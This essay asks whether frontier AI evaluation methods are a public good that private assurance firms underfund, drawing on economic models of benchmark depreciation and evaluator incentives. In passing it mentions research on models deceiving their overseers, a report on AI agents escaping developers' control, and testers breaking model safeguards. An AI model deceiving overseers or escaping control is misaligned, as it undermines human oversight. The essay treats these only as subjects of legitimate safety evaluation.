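# Is frontier AI evaluation methodology a public good that private assurance firms underprovide?

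## What does evaluating a frontier model involve, and who pays for it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating one means testing what it can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that train the models, use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with which protections. Governments use them to track risks such as AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers test their own models. A small field of outside evaluators, made up of companies, charities and government bodies, also tests them.

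Demand for outside evaluators is rising. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in September 2026 executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that voluntarily commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. If private firms take on more of the testing, someone will still have to produce the knowledge the tests depend on.

One argument for public funding is that some evaluation work benefits everyone who runs or relies on evaluations. This work includes developing shared test methods, researching which threats to test for, and reporting honestly on tests that found nothing or went wrong. A firm that sells evaluations can charge a client for a test but cannot charge everyone else who benefits from this wider work, so it will spend too little on it. On this view, the state should keep doing the work in a public institute,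 even if it buys routine tests from private firms.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that developers use to assess themselves, customers use to choose products, and funders and regulators act on. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, makes the claim about underspending formally. In its model, a private producer captures only a fraction of a valid benchmark's value to society and so invests less than society would want. That result follows almost immediately from assuming the fraction is below one, and evidence is needed to show how far below one it is for real firms.

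The conclusion about a public institute is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Esposito and Zhang ask only for "sustained public or quasi-public investment", which a government could provide through grants without employing any testers. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) write that governments can evaluate models themselves, support private evaluators, or do both. The argument is for a version of doing both, in which the public sector develops methods and private firms run routine tests. Whether that division makes sense depends on what an evaluation involves.

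### From a threat to a report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the British government's testers approach questions such as whether a chatbot could help someone with little training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The paper predates the institute's change of name from the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2025, so details of its practice may have changed.

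Evaluating a frontier model starts with a threat model, which is a reasoned account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and which model abilities would help them. AISI says that without detailed threat modelling it cannot translate test results into assessments of risk. Threat modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which gives a government body an advantage.

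In task design, evaluators turn the threat model into tasks that an AI model can attempt. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps a novice cause mass harm, so evaluators use proxies, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, and then have to establish with domain experts that the proxies reflect the real danger. If the threat is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. For hacking, AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model with access to software tools must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system.

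The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and other techniques to get the best performance from a model. A low score may reflect a weak model or a tester who did not try hard enough. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks and try to break its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds its output back to it. AISI wants access to a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Elicitation can also overstate ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. Even so, it conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could.

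Multiple-choice questions and capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score. Open-ended questions reveal more about a model, but grading them requires a rubric that states what a correct answer must contain. At AISI, domain experts write the rubrics, a language model applies them, and staff calibrate this automatic grader against marks from human experts.

To interpret a score, evaluators need a baseline, such as the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models. The most direct comparison is a human uplift study, which measures whether people do better on a task with the AI system than with existing tools such as internet search. Such studies are slow, so AISI planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of manual elicitation and some expert probing, and a very worrying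 one leads to several weeks of intensive work, possibly with an uplift study. AISI did not know how often a reassuring result from the automated tests would be a false negative.

The developer receives the report before release. The report must contain enough information for the developer to trust the findings and fix any problems, but AISI does not want to reveal its full testing methodology.

### Which parts are reusable

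AISI prepares most of this before the model arrives. Its staff write down the threat model, tasks, baselines, scoring rules, elicitation protocol and even the expected form of the results. They leave the final prompts, set-up and settings until they have access. This practice suggests a workable way to separate evaluation methodology, the reusable knowledge behind a test, from routine testing, the application of an established evaluation to one model. The argument depends on this distinction. The work an evaluator can write down before seeing the model is mostly methodology, and the rest is mostly routine testing.

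| Step | Reusable methodology | Routine testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Account of actors, pathways and the abilities that matter | Check whether the new model has features that open another pathway |
| Task design | Tasks, proxies and evidence that the proxies are valid | Choice of tasks for this model |
| Elicitation | Protocols, scaffolds, separation of tuning from test tasks | Final prompts and settings, attempts to break this model's safeguards |
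| Scoring | Rubrics and calibrated automatic graders | Grading of the answers |
| Interpretation | Human baselines and danger thresholds | Comparison of this model with both |
| Report | Format, and rules on what to disclose | The findings |

The division is weakest at elicitation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some elicitation methods can be developed only through repeated trials on a particular model, so the people who develop them may need as much access as the people who run the test. They add that interpreting the results correctly can require close knowledge of how the evaluation was developed. Test items, the specific questions and tasks, are also a mixed case, since evaluators can reuse them only until models have trained on them or can all solve them.

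An evaluator with a short deadline depends on methods that someone has already developed and paid for. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. It got four, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days is too short to construct a threat model and validate a set of tasks.

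### Four kinds of evaluator

Developers pay for their own tests and are the first to see the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also assessed each other's systems. The public normally learns of the results through a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often lack methodological detail. Developers have much of the necessary expertise and better access to the models than anyone else. But they also clearly benefit from favourable results, which is the main argument for outside evaluators.

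Commercial evaluators sell tests or related services. One of these, Irregular, began in 2023 as Pattern Labs Inc. (SiliconANGLE, *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models*, 2025). Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, "millions in annual revenue", and a partnership with the UK government on vetting models' hacking abilities. The company's press release names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers it works with (Irregular, 2025).

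Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. In January 2026 it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). Its reason was that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its research and evaluations. It raised money from investors and is building products that monitor AI coding agents, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. Anything Apollo published before the change is a nonprofit's work, which matters when judging commercial firms by their record.

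The consulting firm Accenture is a newer entrant. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release acknowledged a possible conflict of interest.

The contract determines who can read a commercial evaluator's report. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how third-party evaluators commonly work under bespoke, confidential agreements whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became a director of Apollo, told NPR that the developers "have all the bargaining power". Thurnherr and colleagues explain that depending on repeat business from the companies it tests gives an evaluator a reason to keep them happy, which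 can compromise its impartiality.

Nonprofit evaluators rely mostly on donations and grants. METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own, is a charity under US tax law, according to its *Privacy Notice*. It lists foundations, individuals and AISI among its donors, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it significant free access to their models. METR has disclosed that this access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It publishes its assessments, including a pilot report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

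Transluce, another nonprofit, launched in October 2024 and built Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce asks for donations in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*.

Nonprofits can take paying clients and receive large grants. FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but caps that income at 10 per cent of its annual revenue, according to its policy page *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that this research nonprofit, which maintains mathematics benchmarks, received a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

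State institutes run on public money. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, counts eleven jurisdictions that now have an AI safety institute or something similar. AISI reports its findings to the British government and to the developers whose models it tests, and publishes part of its work. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since changed its name again. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, gives its present name and duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading unclassified tests for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, helping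 to write guidelines, and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Epoch AI's October grant was more than twice that sum, though it may cover several years. The centre has no permanent head, and former officials say its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which shows that public funding alone does not ensure that methods or results are made public. As recently as April 2026 it had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and NIST posted findings, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

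### How small the field is

The British government often discusses testing as part of a much larger industry, AI assurance, which covers every service that measures or vouches for the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says the UK market has "over 524" companies, whose gross value added in 2024 (the value of what they produce, less what they buy in) was about £1.01 billion. It says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption fall, which would take growth of roughly 30 per cent a year for eleven years. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the study by the technology department (DSIT) where the first two figures originally appeared, had projected £6.53 billion for 2035, assuming the growth of the previous five years continued.

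Very little of this is frontier evaluation. DSIT counts 84 specialised assurance companies among the 524, with £0.36 billion of the value added. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 businesses that check AI for their own use. They sell advice, training and compliance procedures as well as technical tools, and the specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. The figures exclude nonprofits and academic institutes, so they would not include an organisation like METR. The head of a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies told NPR that the evaluation field consists of "a few dozens" of organisations worldwide. The £1.01 billion therefore can't be used to estimate what anyone spends on testing frontier models, let alone on working out how to test them.

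## In what sense is evaluation methodology a public good?

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who don't pay. Private goods, such as rice, are both rival and excludable, while public goods, such as national defence, are neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* also covers the two mixed cases. Club goods, such as a film in a cinema, are excludable but not rival. Common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, are rival, but it is hard to stop people from using them.

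A good can move from one class to another. Radio was a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. The encyclopedia also mentions a suggestion that public provision may itself make a good public, since nobody will bother to find a way to charge for something the government gives away. Both points apply to evaluation methodology. A method for testing models is an idea, so any number of evaluators can use it at once. Whether it is excludable depends mostly on whether the people who developed it publish it.

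### How much is worth producing

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out how much of a public good a society should produce. It should continue up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

A marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to one user, and the marginal cost is what that unit costs to make. When someone buys rice, only that person's benefit counts, because nobody else can eat it. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so we add up the benefits to all of them but count the cost only once. Macmillan's *Public Goods* explains that people consume a public good together, but its production costs are like those of any other good.

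Suppose a better way of grading open-ended answers would cost 10 to develop and would save each of eight evaluators 3. The total saving would be 24, leaving the group 14 better off. An evaluator that developed it alone would spend 10 to save 3, so none would do so. If all eight split the cost, each would pay 1.25 and gain 1.75. But an evaluator that stayed out while the other seven paid would keep the full 3, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

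The method might still get built. Four evaluators would save 12 between them, enough to cover the cost, and they could agree to build it if they were sure nobody else would. Or one firm could develop the method, keep it secret and charge the other seven 2 each. It would take in 14, save 3 itself and finish 7 ahead after covering the cost. But charging may put some evaluators off, even though another user costs nothing once the method exists. Those evaluators would lose the benefit, and nobody would save anything by excluding them.

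Samuelson's condition also implies that a group can spend too much on evaluation methodology, even if it is a public good. If a second improvement costs another 10 and saves each evaluator 2, it is worth 16 in total and the group should pay for it. A third that costs 10 and saves each evaluator 1 is worth only 8, so the group should not pay for it.

Bergstrom's *Allocation and Distribution* (2002), a lecture on public finance, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with finding the same condition before Samuelson. It adds that what people would give up for a public good usually depends on how much money they have, so the right amount of it can depend on how a society distributes income. This hardly matters when evaluators are counting their own savings, but it matters more for the wider public, because a poor household may be willing to pay less than a rich one for the same protection from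 a cyberattack.

### What kind of good each output is

The outputs of evaluation work differ on both properties. In the table, publication destroys value if an output becomes less useful for testing once developers can read it.

| Output | Rival? | Excludable? | Does publication destroy value? | Kind of good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical procedures | No | Barely, if readers are to trust the results | No | Public good |
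| Evaluation software | No | Yes, through a licence or a paid service | No | Public good if open-source, club good if sold |
| Elicitation techniques | No | Yes, through secrecy | Sometimes, since developers can block a known way around their safeguards | Secret by default, public good once published |
| Threat models | No | Yes, through secrecy or classification | Rarely, but the details may help attackers | Public good in outline, club good in detail |
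| Test items | Over time, because exposure leaves less for later users | Yes, until they leak | Yes | Club good while private, common-pool resource once published |
| Negative results | No | Yes, because outsiders don't know they exist | No | Secret by default, public good once published |

Statistical procedures come closest to a textbook public good. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data behind its estimates, so anyone can reuse or correct them. An evaluator could keep its procedures secret, but then its clients would have little reason to believe the results. Negative results also lose no value when published, but an evaluator can withhold them without anyone noticing.

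A firm can also keep its elicitation techniques and threat models to itself. Both are non-rival, so when several firms develop them separately, society pays several times for the same knowledge. For the most sensitive threat models, a club of developers, evaluators and officials is probably better than full publication, though someone still has to pay for what the club shares. The case for public funding therefore doesn't depend on every part of evaluation methodology being a public good in the strict sense, because non-rivalry is enough to make wide sharing valuable.

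Test items fit the public-good argument least well, because a developer that trains a model on the questions spoils them for everyone else. In this respect a published benchmark is more like a fishery, which use can deplete, than like national defence. Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark a public good once people use it as a public standard, because one group's use does not prevent another's. That is true of groups that only measure with it, and they include the harm from training in their formal model.

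### How test items wear out

Esposito and Zhang divide the benchmark score of an AI system *i* into three parts:

sᵢ = qᵢ + ξᵢ + εᵢ / Bₜ

Here qᵢ is the system's true quality, which nobody can observe directly. ξᵢ is systematic bias, for example from training on the test, and εᵢ is random noise. Bₜ is the benchmark's validity at time *t*. The noise is divided by validity, so halving validity doubles the typical random error and quadruples its variance. A benchmark's scores therefore become less precise signals of quality as its validity falls, which is the paper's Proposition 1.

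Validity depends on how well the items separate better models from worse ones. The discriminating power of item *j* is

dⱼ = φ(θⱼ − cₜ)(1 − zⱼ)

where θⱼ is the item's difficulty and cₜ is the capability of frontier models. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so an item works best when its difficulty matches the frontier. An item that every model solves, or that every model fails, separates nothing. The last symbol, zⱼ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures exposure, meaning how predictable the item has become because models trained on it or developers tuned their systems for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give an apparent example. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old ones.

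The validity of the whole benchmark is the weighted sum of its items' discriminating power, with ωⱼ as the weight on item *j*:

Bₜ = Σⱼ ωⱼ dⱼ

Suppose there are five unexposed items with difficulties from 1 to 5 and weights of 1, and φ is 1 for an exact match with the frontier, 0.5 for a gap of one, 0.1 for a gap of two and 0 beyond that. With the frontier at 3, validity is 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.2. With the frontier at 5, it is 1.6. At 7, it is 0.1, all from the hardest item. If developers had half-learned every item (zⱼ = 0.5), each figure would be half as large. More generally, as models improve, easy items stop contributing and the remaining signal comes from items near the frontier (Proposition 2).

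Proposition 3 concerns the cost of replacing test items. Let C(θ) be the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items cost more (C′ > 0) and that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last (C″ > 0), because few experts can write the hardest questions. A useful new item's difficulty must be near the frontier, so the item costs about C(cₜ), which rises faster and faster as models improve.

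Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. These workers typically earned more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after controls for field, credentials and experience. This supports the assumption that harder items cost more, but it is much weaker evidence that cost rises faster as difficulty increases. The tasks also included training work as well as evaluation.

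The model then follows validity from one period to the next:

Bₜ₊₁ = [1 − δ(cₜ, zₜ)]Bₜ + A(Hₜ, Iₜ, aₜ)

The depreciation rate δ is the share of validity that a benchmark loses in each period. It rises with frontier capability cₜ and overall exposure zₜ. Renewal, A, rises with access to expert question-writers (Hₜ), investment (Iₜ) and the accountability of the institution in charge (aₜ). If δ and A stayed constant, validity would settle at A/δ. A benchmark that lost half its validity every year would need enough new items each year to replace that half. So a one-time grant for a benchmark pays for something temporary, whereas a good statistical procedure can last for decades.

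These formulas describe how well a benchmark tells frontier models apart, which is what matters for a leaderboard. Safety testers often want to know instead whether a model has reached a fixed capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Items near that threshold remain useful for this however far the frontier moves, provided that models have not trained on them. But once every new model passes, the test no longer provides reassurance, and evaluators need harder tasks or another kind of evidence to judge how large the danger is.

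### Two tests that ran out

Esposito and Zhang do not estimate δ, but FrontierMath Tier 4 suggests that it can be very high. The benchmark began as 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, some of which could take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3 per cent of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98 per cent for the company's new model. On these figures, it took fourteen months for a test that the best models almost entirely failed to become nearly useless for comparing them.

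The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch changed the problems between them. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4, so 19 of the original 50 problems were flawed. Some early failures may have been correct answers that a faulty answer key rejected. Astra solved nearly all of the corrected set less than three months after its release.

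Exposure does not seem to have been the main cause. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. But according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the other 20. Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant, and the comparison predates Astra. Still, it suggests that better models were the cause, which in the formula means that cₜ rose while zⱼ may have stayed low.

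Epoch has since helped to produce a replacement. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent. No answer key can leak, because nobody knows the answers. Nobody had to commission the questions either, since they came from an existing list of 652 open problems, so this benchmark is an exception to the rising cost in Proposition 3. But each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution. Testers would also probably struggle to find a similar stock of open questions about, say, helping a novice to make a pathogen.

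METR has too few long tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs for a task. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. To locate that point reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

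METR also found that the shortage makes its results more sensitive to how it analyses them, as expected from Proposition 1. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older ones.

New long tasks would be expensive even if experts were plentiful, because people must be paid for the hours they spend attempting them. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to try them, and takes the mean of the successful times. One successful attempt at a 16-hour task takes about two working days, and METR also has to pay for failed attempts.

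### Publishing the method but not the questions

Evaluators can do little about model progress, but they can limit a benchmark's exposure. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answers, and publishing its design, which is the account of what it measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

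Esposito and Zhang reach a similar position through their depreciation equation. In this equation, publishing live items raises exposure, which raises δ and lowers future validity. Publishing procedures, such as how the institution selects question-writers and checks for contamination, raises accountability, which increases renewal. Both results follow from the paper's assumptions about exposure and accountability, so they clarify the trade-off but don't prove that openness about procedures will improve a benchmark in practice.

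Content and design are also hard to separate. Truong and colleagues treat the rule for marking answers as private content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things evaluators should disclose. Outside experts can't judge whether a test of dangerous biological knowledge is sound without knowing what counts as a correct answer, but a published rubric may give much of the answer away.

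Private questions can leak even if the evaluator never publishes them. An evaluator that tests a commercial model through the developer's servers sends the full text of every question to the developer, which could log the questions and later train on them. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, it looks for a hosting company that won't keep the data. Truong and colleagues add that evaluators have to keep rotating or replacing private items, so keeping questions private doesn't avoid the expense of renewing the test.

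Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test, studying the questions a model got wrong or confirming that no developer saw the items beforehand. Truong and colleagues raise these problems with SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from Scale AI, a company that also sells training data to developers. If Scale's tests resemble the data it sells, its customers' models may score well for that reason alone, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell.

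Outsiders also cannot check the answers to private tests. Epoch's June update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and a reader who could see only two Tier 4 problems could not have found the errors in the other 48. Some researchers would therefore publish everything and continually add new items to deal with contamination. They also object that private tests favour whoever has special access, and OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch is a clear example.

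Partial remedies exist. Epoch has published 12 of the 338 problems in the current FrontierMath set, and it can compare scores on problems that a developer has and has not seen. Evaluators could also publish items once every frontier model solves them. Under Esposito and Zhang's formula, such items have almost no power left to distinguish between models, but publishing them might reveal the pattern of similar items still in use.

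Keeping benchmark items private may not always make scores more meaningful to users. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI providers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. When the benchmarks switched from public to private items and weights, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most of them but widened on a few. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test, and it covers ordinary customers' needs more than dangerous capabilities.

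Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, accept that evaluators must keep replacing benchmarks but argue that replacement alone leaves oversight always behind. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether each test still measures the ability or risk it was designed for, and they want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone revalidates it. This work produces knowledge that lasts longer than the test items. An evaluator can publish a study of why a test stopped working without revealing any questions still in use, and other evaluators can use the study to design their own tests.

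## Why would a commercial evaluator spend too little on it?

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why private firms spend less on basic research than it is worth to society. The results are often useful in fields where the firm that paid for them sells nothing. They may also take years to earn money, and most firms dislike the wait and the risk. Nelson expected companies with a wide range of products to do more basic research than specialists, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

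On this reasoning, a developer such as Google has a stronger motive than a specialist evaluator to pay for general evaluation methods. Google can use a better measure of model ability when it trains models, decides on releases and designs products, whereas a specialist evaluator can use it only in the tests it sells.

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect underinvestment in research: it is risky, the firm that does it can keep only part of the value, and knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it. A large corporation can spread the risk over many projects, but a small evaluator with two or three methods in development can't.

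Knowledge is also hard to sell because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an evaluator finds a new way around a developer's safeguards and offers to sell it. The developer will want proof that it works, and that proof may be enough for its own staff to figure out the method. Arrow doubted that any patent law could fully solve this, because using knowledge reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. He expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful only for further research.

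### How large the shortfall could be

Esposito and Zhang put the point about keeping only part of the value into their formal model. Let V(B) be what a benchmark of validity B is worth to society, and let C(I) be the cost of investing an amount I in it. (This is a different cost function from C(θ), the price of a single test item.) A planner who counted everyone's benefit would choose I to make V(B) − C(I) as large as possible. The planner would keep investing until

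V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is the value of a little more investment, which depends on how much it raises validity and how much that extra validity is worth. The right side is what the extra investment costs.

A private firm receives only a share α of the value, where α lies between 0 and 1. This is the appropriable share. The firm maximises αV(B) − C(I), so it stops when

αV′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

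The two conditions differ only by the α. At any level of investment, the firm gains less than society does from investing more. Since each extra unit of investment also adds less value than the one before, the firm stops too early (Proposition 4 in the paper).

Suppose, for example, that investing I costs I and is worth 20√I to society. One more unit of investment then adds 10/√I of value, which equals its cost of 1 when I = 100. The firm's condition is 10α/√I = 1, so it invests 100α².

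| Share the firm keeps (α) | Firm's investment | Value to society | Value minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 180 | 99 |
| Social optimum | 100 | 200 | 100 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on the shape of the value curve. If the value were 100 times the natural logarithm of I, the optimum would still be 100, but a firm with α = 0.3 would invest 30 instead of 9.

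At α = 0.9 the firm invests 19 less than it should, but society loses only 1, because the benefits of the missing investment would have only slightly exceeded its cost. At α = 0.3 society loses 49. A public programme has its own costs and errors, so it is worth having only if α is low enough that the loss from underinvestment exceeds them.

Nobody has measured α for evaluation work. Esposito and Zhang list its value as an open question and ask whether it varies between domains. It probably does, and Arrow's analysis suggests that it also varies with the size of the improvement. Suppose a test costs 100 to run, and an inventor who can charge royalties finds a way to run it for 90. The inventor can charge a royalty of 10 per test and keep the whole saving. If the new method instead cuts the cost to 20, the most profitable royalty might be 50, which would bring the price down to 70. Clients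 would then save 30 per test, and the inventor would receive none of that saving. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions.

The paper's pay data, which come from micro1, the platform that supplies expert evaluators, aren't enough to determine how large α is. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that pay doesn't reflect the full social value of hard test items. They also suggest that current rates may be too low, and recommend that public institutes set up programmes to recruit and pay elite evaluators. A company like micro1 would presumably benefit from such programmes, which is a reason to want data from other sources even if the pay figures are accurate.

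### Spending too little and keeping methods secret

A firm may spend too little on methodology, or it may spend a reasonable amount and keep what it learns to itself. The argument for public funding often treats these two failures as one. Arrow separated them and saw that fixing one can make the other worse, because a firm usually captures more of the value of its knowledge by limiting others' use of it.

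In the same example, suppose a firm that publishes its methods keeps a share of 0.3 of the value they create. It invests 9, makes a profit of 9 and leaves society 51 better off. If it keeps the methods secret, only its own clients benefit, which halves the value to 10√I, but the firm can charge them for most of it and keeps a share of 0.8. It then invests 16 and makes a profit of 16, while society gains only 24. The secretive firm spends nearly twice as much on methodology but does less than half as much good, so judging the two firms by their research budgets would favor the wrong one.

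Client confidentiality mainly keeps evaluators from sharing what they learn. They learn a good deal about elicitation by working on a particular unreleased model, and a contract may forbid them to publish any of it, but they can still use some of it on the next job. Confidentiality also weakens the incentive to invest, though less directly, because a firm can't build a reputation on work it can't publish.

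An evaluator that expects to publish its method has less reason to develop one, because rivals will use it at once. If it keeps the method secret to prevent copying, the investment may be profitable, but rivals have to repeat the work.

An evaluator that depends on repeat business has good reason to make its tests faster and cheaper. It has less reason to develop a test that will find problems serious enough to delay a client's release. A rule requiring publication wouldn't help, because there would be no such test to publish. But a developer that fears a public failure after release may want the most demanding test it can get, and would go back to the firm that provides it.

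Developers pay to find faults that would cost them money, so some tests have no natural buyer. If a model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and they will have had no say in its testing budget. Legal liability, regulation or concern for its reputation may make the developer take some account of them. Without these pressures, nobody would pay an evaluator for the test, however good the method is.

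Yet early outside evaluators did examine harms of this kind. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, found that those working with frontier developers seemed to focus entirely on extreme risks and neglect broader ones, such as harm to economic and political systems. But of the six outside evaluators they listed in September 2023, only Scale AI was a conventional company. The others were nonprofits or university groups, so the list reflects the priorities of donors and researchers more than demand from clients.

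The right remedy depends on which failure causes the underspending. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the government's two basic tools for supporting research. Stronger property rights would raise α but would also let a method's owner keep others from using it. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, warns that patents may not speed up progress when what they cover is mainly an input to further research. Many evaluation methods are such inputs.

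A subsidy avoids that problem if it comes with a duty to publish. In the example, a firm with α = 0.3 would invest the full 100 if the government paid 70 per cent of the cost, because the firm's share of the cost would then equal its share of the value. In general the right subsidy rate is 1 − α, so the government needs to know α to set it.

### Influence over what a test measures

Proposition 4 treats investment in validity as a single quantity. Esposito and Zhang also consider what the money buys, and argue that firms whose systems are tested will try to steer tests towards their own strengths. In their model, the weight on test item *j* becomes

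ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λℓᵢaᵢⱼ

Here ωⱼ⁰ is the weight that the item would otherwise have, and ℓᵢ is the effort that firm *i* puts into influencing the test. The term aᵢⱼ indicates whether the item favours that firm, and λ measures how easily outsiders can sway the design. The firm's payoff is

Πᵢ = R(sᵢ) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓᵢ)

where R(sᵢ) is the reward for its score, C is what it spends on making the system better (e_q) and on tuning it to the benchmark (e_b), and κ is the cost of influence. According to Proposition 5, firms have more to gain from influence when more depends on the score and when the design process is easier to sway.

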